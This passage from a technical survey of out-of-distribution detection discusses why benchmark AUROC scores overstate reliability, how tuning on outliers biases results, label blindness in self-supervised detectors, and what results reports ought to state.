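But models can agree and all be wrong. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², and several models fit straight lines to large samples with x between 0 and 1. Each finds a line close to y = x − 1/6, which is within about 0.17 of the true value in that range. At x = 10, they all predict about 9.8, while the true value is 100. Valentin warns that this can happen with linear models and with models that fall back on the same default prediction far from their training data. The definition still excludes x = 10, because it also requires the models' uncertainty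 estimates to be reliable, but a detector that measures only agreement would count x = 10 as in-distribution.

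## What benchmark scores show about these limits

Published detectors often have AUROCs above 0.9 on benchmarks, although no detector is guaranteed to beat chance on every outlier distribution. The high scores are possible because a benchmark tests only a few outlier distributions, and researchers can design detectors for those distributions.

### How researchers produce a score

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers. Their procedure is typical:

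1. Take a classifier trained on ImageNet, which serves as the in-distribution data.
2. Choose outlier datasets that share no classes with ImageNet. They used eight, in four categories: "near" (objects similar to those in ImageNet), "far" (such as the plants and animals of iNaturalist), "extreme" (handwritten digits and small clothing pictures) and "synthetic" (artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures).
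3. Compute the detector's score for every test image, and an AUROC for each outlier dataset.
4. Average the AUROCs.

Krumpl and colleagues count everything outside the support of P as an outlier, but their experiment tests only eight outlier datasets. Because AUROC is linear in Q, the average over these datasets equals the AUROC against a single Q that draws from each of them equally often. A high average therefore shows good performance only against that one outlier distribution.

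Outlier data can also influence a detector's design. Krumpl and colleagues describe their detectors as needing no outliers, yet they tuned the settings on a validation set that included some. A researcher who tries ten scoring rules and publishes the one that works best on the usual datasets has also fitted the rule to those datasets. In *A Variational Information Theoretic Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Jiang and Sundaramoorthi derive a detector's features from stated assumptions about the outlier distribution, which makes the design's dependence on outliers explicit.

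### Testing on a third dataset

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) measures how much better a detector scores when it is tested on the same kind of outlier used to tune it. Its procedure, OD-test, takes in-distribution images from one dataset, outliers for tuning from a second, and outliers for testing from a third.

One detector was an ordinary classifier trained to separate the first two datasets. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on new images from those datasets but averaged 68% on a third, where guessing would give 50%. ODIN, the best method on larger images, had an average accuracy below 80%. It slightly alters each image and rescales the class probabilities before taking the largest one.

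These figures are accuracies measured at a threshold chosen using the tuning outliers, so part of the drop may occur because that threshold doesn't suit the new ones. OD-test also has its own family of outliers, made up of common image collections and random noise.

### Features that a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues separated the errors that come from a detector's scoring rule from those that come from the underlying classifier. They used four ImageNet classifiers: two ResNets and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The outliers came from iNaturalist, from Textures (pictures of surface patterns), and from ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of classes that are in a larger version of ImageNet but don't overlap with the usual 1,000.

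For each classifier and outlier dataset, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, to separate in-distribution features from outlier features. Unlike an ordinary detector, the oracle is trained on labelled examples of both. It still could not separate the two groups cleanly on held-out images from the harder outlier datasets. They call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 an irreducible error, because no detector that uses only the features can recover information that the classifier has discarded.

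"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because the oracle uses a flat boundary and a curved one might do better. For example, if the outliers surround the in-distribution features, a threshold on distance from the centre can separate the two groups when a flat boundary can't. But no boundary can separate inputs whose features coincide.

Li and colleagues produced such a case in a small experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class had an AUROC of 0.537. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks by features that dogs also have.

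Even when some features reveal the outliers, variation in the others can hide the difference. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each following a standard normal distribution under P, and outliers differ only by a shift of 5 in one of them. A detector that uses only that feature has an AUROC above 0.999, but one that measures distance from the mean across all 512 has an AUROC of only about 0.7.

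Li and colleagues measured this effect in real classifiers. They pooled the in-distribution and outlier features, found the directions in which the pooled features vary most, and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

A developer needs outlier data to choose the directions, and directions chosen for one kind of outlier can be wrong for another. With the smaller vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen using ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist much worse. Directions chosen for either of those two datasets also did worse on the other datasets.

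Scores based on class probabilities have a different weakness, since classifiers can be uncertain about ordinary images and confident about outliers. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues used only those photographs as the in-distribution data, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. The classifiers were also often confident about striped patterns from Textures, and these scores did little better than chance on them. Across 14 models and three outlier datasets, a threshold on the largest class probability that accepted 95% of ImageNet images also accepted an average of 66.5% of outliers.

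One of the language tests is open to objection. The outliers were sentence pairs drawn from image captions, and a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of them. But these pairs have the same three possible labels as the training pairs, so a developer who cares only about detecting new classes or wrong answers may want the model to accept most of them.

### Larger models and other remedies

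Larger models trained on more data detect outliers better, but the improvement is slow. For a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still below 0.95, and the best ordinary detector scored lower.

Some gains from pretraining also occur because the models have already seen labeled images that resemble the test outliers. In a comparison of 54 models, a few were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD than models with similar ImageNet accuracy. Those few had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes.

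Ensemble methods train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is an outlier. Li and colleagues object that this kind of uncertainty shrinks as the in-distribution sample grows, even though the outliers are just as different from the training data. They tested a related method, which keeps a probability distribution over the parameters of a linear layer. With more training data, that distribution narrowed and detection got worse.

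Li and colleagues' argument against ensembles applies only to models whose outputs the data can fully determine. A linear layer has few parameters, so enough data can determine its output everywhere. But a more flexible model can have many parameter settings that agree on the support of P and disagree outside it, and no amount of data from P would remove that disagreement. Whether the networks in a real ensemble differ in useful ways outside the support depends on how they were trained.

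Li and colleagues also tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about auxiliary images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it improved the detection of most new-class datasets but not of MNIST digits. In Hendrycks and colleagues' test with emojis, however, the benefit did carry over to very different outliers. Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure reduced the classifier's accuracy on changed images of familiar classes by more than 10%, which matters most to developers who want the classifier to cope with such images.

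Adding an explicit "other" class had similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network classified bottles and cans as "other", but it was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

Generative models that fit P better did not reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs better. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian cloud to each class's features in an ImageNet classifier, then deliberately made the clouds' shapes less accurate, step by step. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images fairly well but Textures images very poorly. Zhang and Wischik defend the likelihood ratio, and Li and colleagues also call it the right target. These failures are not evidence against it.

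Müller and Hein, in *Mahalanobis++*, trace the uneven results of the Mahalanobis distance to large differences in the length of the feature vectors, and rescale every vector to the same length. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that this version beat the original in 93% of comparisons on a convolutional network and 61% on vision transformers. They also proposed keeping only the main directions of the training features, which improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on the convolutional network. Neither version was often among the best detectors on their small-image datasets. Both changes use only in-distribution data, so they can remove a general source of noise but cannot identify the directions that matter for a particular Q.

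### Detectors trained without class labels

Some detectors use features from a network trained without class labels. SimCLR, for example, trains a network to match two altered versions of the same photograph, and a detector can then flag images whose features are far from those of the training images. In *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove that such detectors must fail under certain conditions, a failure they call label blindness.

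Suppose each picture shows one coloured shape, and colour and shape are independent. The classes are colours. P produces red and green shapes, and Q produces blue ones with the same mix of shapes. The network trains on a substitute task that involves only shape. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Training keeps all the information that the substitute task requires and discards everything else.
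2. Colour is independent of shape, so it does not help with the task, and the features contain no information about it.
3. Choosing only red and green pictures for training does not change the mix of shapes, so it creates no link between colour and shape.
4. The features therefore have the same distribution under P and Q, and any score computed from them has an AUROC of 0.5.

Unlike the general impossibility proofs, this proof shows which outliers the detector will miss. But its conditions are strong, because the outliers must differ from P only in the part of the input that the substitute task ignores. If Q produced blue stars and P produced no stars, the features could reveal the difference.

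The first step is also an idealization, because real networks do not compress so thoroughly. Yang, Yu and Desell cover the approximate case with Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate when the features carry little information about whether an input came from P or Q. With equal numbers of inputs from each, every detector has an error rate of at least 44% if the features carry 0.01 bits of this information, and at least 32% if they carry 0.1 bits.

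To look for label blindness in practice, they built a benchmark in which outliers closely resemble in-distribution images. From each dataset, they chose a quarter of the classes at random as outliers and trained on the rest. The datasets contain photographs of faces labelled by expression, cars labelled by make, model and year, and dishes of food. The first five rows of the table give AUROCs on this benchmark, averaged over three random splits. The last row uses CIFAR-10 images as the outliers instead.

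| Detector | Outliers | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier with labels, largest class probability | Held-out classes | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | Held-out classes | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Network trained to recognize rotations, nearest neighbours | Held-out classes | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |
| Diffusion model, reconstruction error | Held-out classes | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
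| CLIPN, best of three scores for each dataset | Held-out classes | 0.587 | 0.811 | 0.849 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.998 |

When P is a distribution of faces, the SimCLR detector is almost perfect at detecting CIFAR-10 images but close to chance at detecting faces with an unfamiliar expression. A benchmark that used only CIFAR-10 would not have revealed this weakness.

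CLIPN is a vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text. Yang, Yu and Desell used it without further training, and they attribute its good results on cars and food to pretraining captions that name car models and dishes. But captions containing "angry" often accompanied pictures without a human face, such as one of a fist.

The experiments do not show that the proof's conditions hold exactly. The gap was also smaller when the held-out classes came from CIFAR-10, whose classes look less alike. SimCLR scored 0.776 there, and the classifier trained with labels scored 0.853.

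Labels reduce the problem but don't solve it. The classifier with labels reached only 0.708 on faces, and Li and colleagues' airplane, cat and truck classifier also had labels. Yang, Yu and Desell accept detectors trained without labels where the training task is closely related to the classes, or where developers expect only outliers that look very different from P.

### Rankings that change with the outliers

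The best detector also depends on the outliers and on the classifier. Krumpl and colleagues compared ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet that differed only in training method. The category of outlier explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of classifier and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the classifier or the detector alone.

No detector was best throughout. SCALE, which rescales activations inside the network, had the best average rank, but it was only 5.15 out of 21. Like several other strong detectors, it performed at or near its best on the classifier with the original, standard training. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that designers developed these methods on that classifier. Newer training methods change the activation patterns that such detectors rely on.

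More accurate classifiers were not always better at detection either. The average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard classifier, and then declined slightly.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier grouped outlier datasets as near, mid or far by their distance from P in the features of CLIP, a vision-language model. The grouping depends on P, so house numbers count as mid when P is CIFAR-10 but far when P is TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On a convolutional network, scores based on the classifier's raw outputs did best against near outliers, and scores based on the geometry of the features did better as the distance grew. On vision transformers, most of the leading scores measure how badly a few main directions reconstruct an image's features.

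They then tried to predict which detectors would suit a new classifier, using eight measurements of how tightly its training features cluster by class. The predictor returns a shortlist of detectors. They fitted it on one type of convolutional network, applied it to another, and judged it by regret, the amount by which the best detector on the shortlist falls short of the best of all 22. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, the shortlist cut average regret by 55% for near outliers, 75% for mid and 80% for far.

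This measure is generous, because the shortlist contained about eight detectors and a developer without outliers would not know which of them was best. Random shortlists of the same size achieved more than half of the reduction. The predictor did better than random shortlists between the two convolutional networks, but about the same on ImageNet models and vision transformers. The predictor needs no outliers for the new classifier, but it was trained on which detectors worked on the benchmark's outlier datasets, so it assumes that future outliers will resemble those.

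### Vision-language models

A vision-language model can classify images without training on P, by comparing each image with short texts such as "a photo of a cat". The detector MCM flags an image if even the best-matching text is a weak match. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) extend MCM by averaging its score over several layers of the model. They choose the layers using only unlabelled in-distribution images.

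The table gives detection rates at a false alarm rate of 5%, with ImageNet as P and the same CLIP model throughout. GL-MCM is an earlier variant of MCM. SUN and Places contain photographs of scenes.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MCM | 69% | 63% | 56% | 43% | 58% | 43% |
| GL-MCM | 83% | 69% | 62% | 45% | 65% | 45% |
| Several layers | 84% | 54% | 64% | 74% | 69% | 54% |

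Using several layers gives the best average, mostly because of a large gain on Textures, but it gives the worst result on SUN. With a slightly different CLIP model, using several layers beats MCM on all four datasets. Meza De la Jara and colleagues also report that the best layers differ from one in-distribution dataset to another.

For models that chat about images, even P is hard to specify. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *OODBench* that these models have no fixed list of classes and that companies often keep the training data secret. They therefore define an outlier as an object that a model is unlikely to have learned well, either because it is incidental to the scene or because it looks unusual. They search for objects that CLIP-like models match poorly with their names, and people then check the selection.

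The resulting benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, and ten leading models did markedly worse on it than on ordinary images. The benchmark measures whether a model recognizes the object, not whether it can flag the image as unfamiliar. Some of the drop comes from the selection method, which favours objects that similar models find difficult.

### What a useful report of results would state

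A useful report of a score would first name the outlier family, as in "AUROC 0.997 with faces as P and CIFAR-10 as the outliers". If it says only "AUROC 0.997 for outlier detection", readers may expect the same result for unfamiliar facial expressions.

It would also give the worst result within that family. In the table above, the average of 69% for several layers applies only if outliers come equally often from the four datasets. If 80% resembled SUN and 20% resembled Textures, the detection rate would be 58%, lower than GL-MCM's 64%. The lowest figure, 54%, is safer because the detection rate is linear in Q, so no mixture of the four datasets would give a lower rate, apart from sampling error.

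The worst case depends on how finely the report divides the outliers. A detector can do reasonably well on Textures as a whole while performing close to chance on its striped patterns. If the groups can be arbitrarily small, the outliers that a detector misses can be a group of their own, with a detection rate of zero. The report therefore has to state whether its worst case is over datasets, classes or smaller groups.

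Finally, the report would give the source of any tuning data, including outliers used to choose a threshold, a layer or the directions in feature space, and ideally those used to choose between methods. For a pretrained model, it would also give the source of the pretraining data, which may contain classes that the benchmark treats as new. If the company behind the model keeps that data secret, outside researchers cannot rule out this overlap, and the report should include that caveat next to the score.
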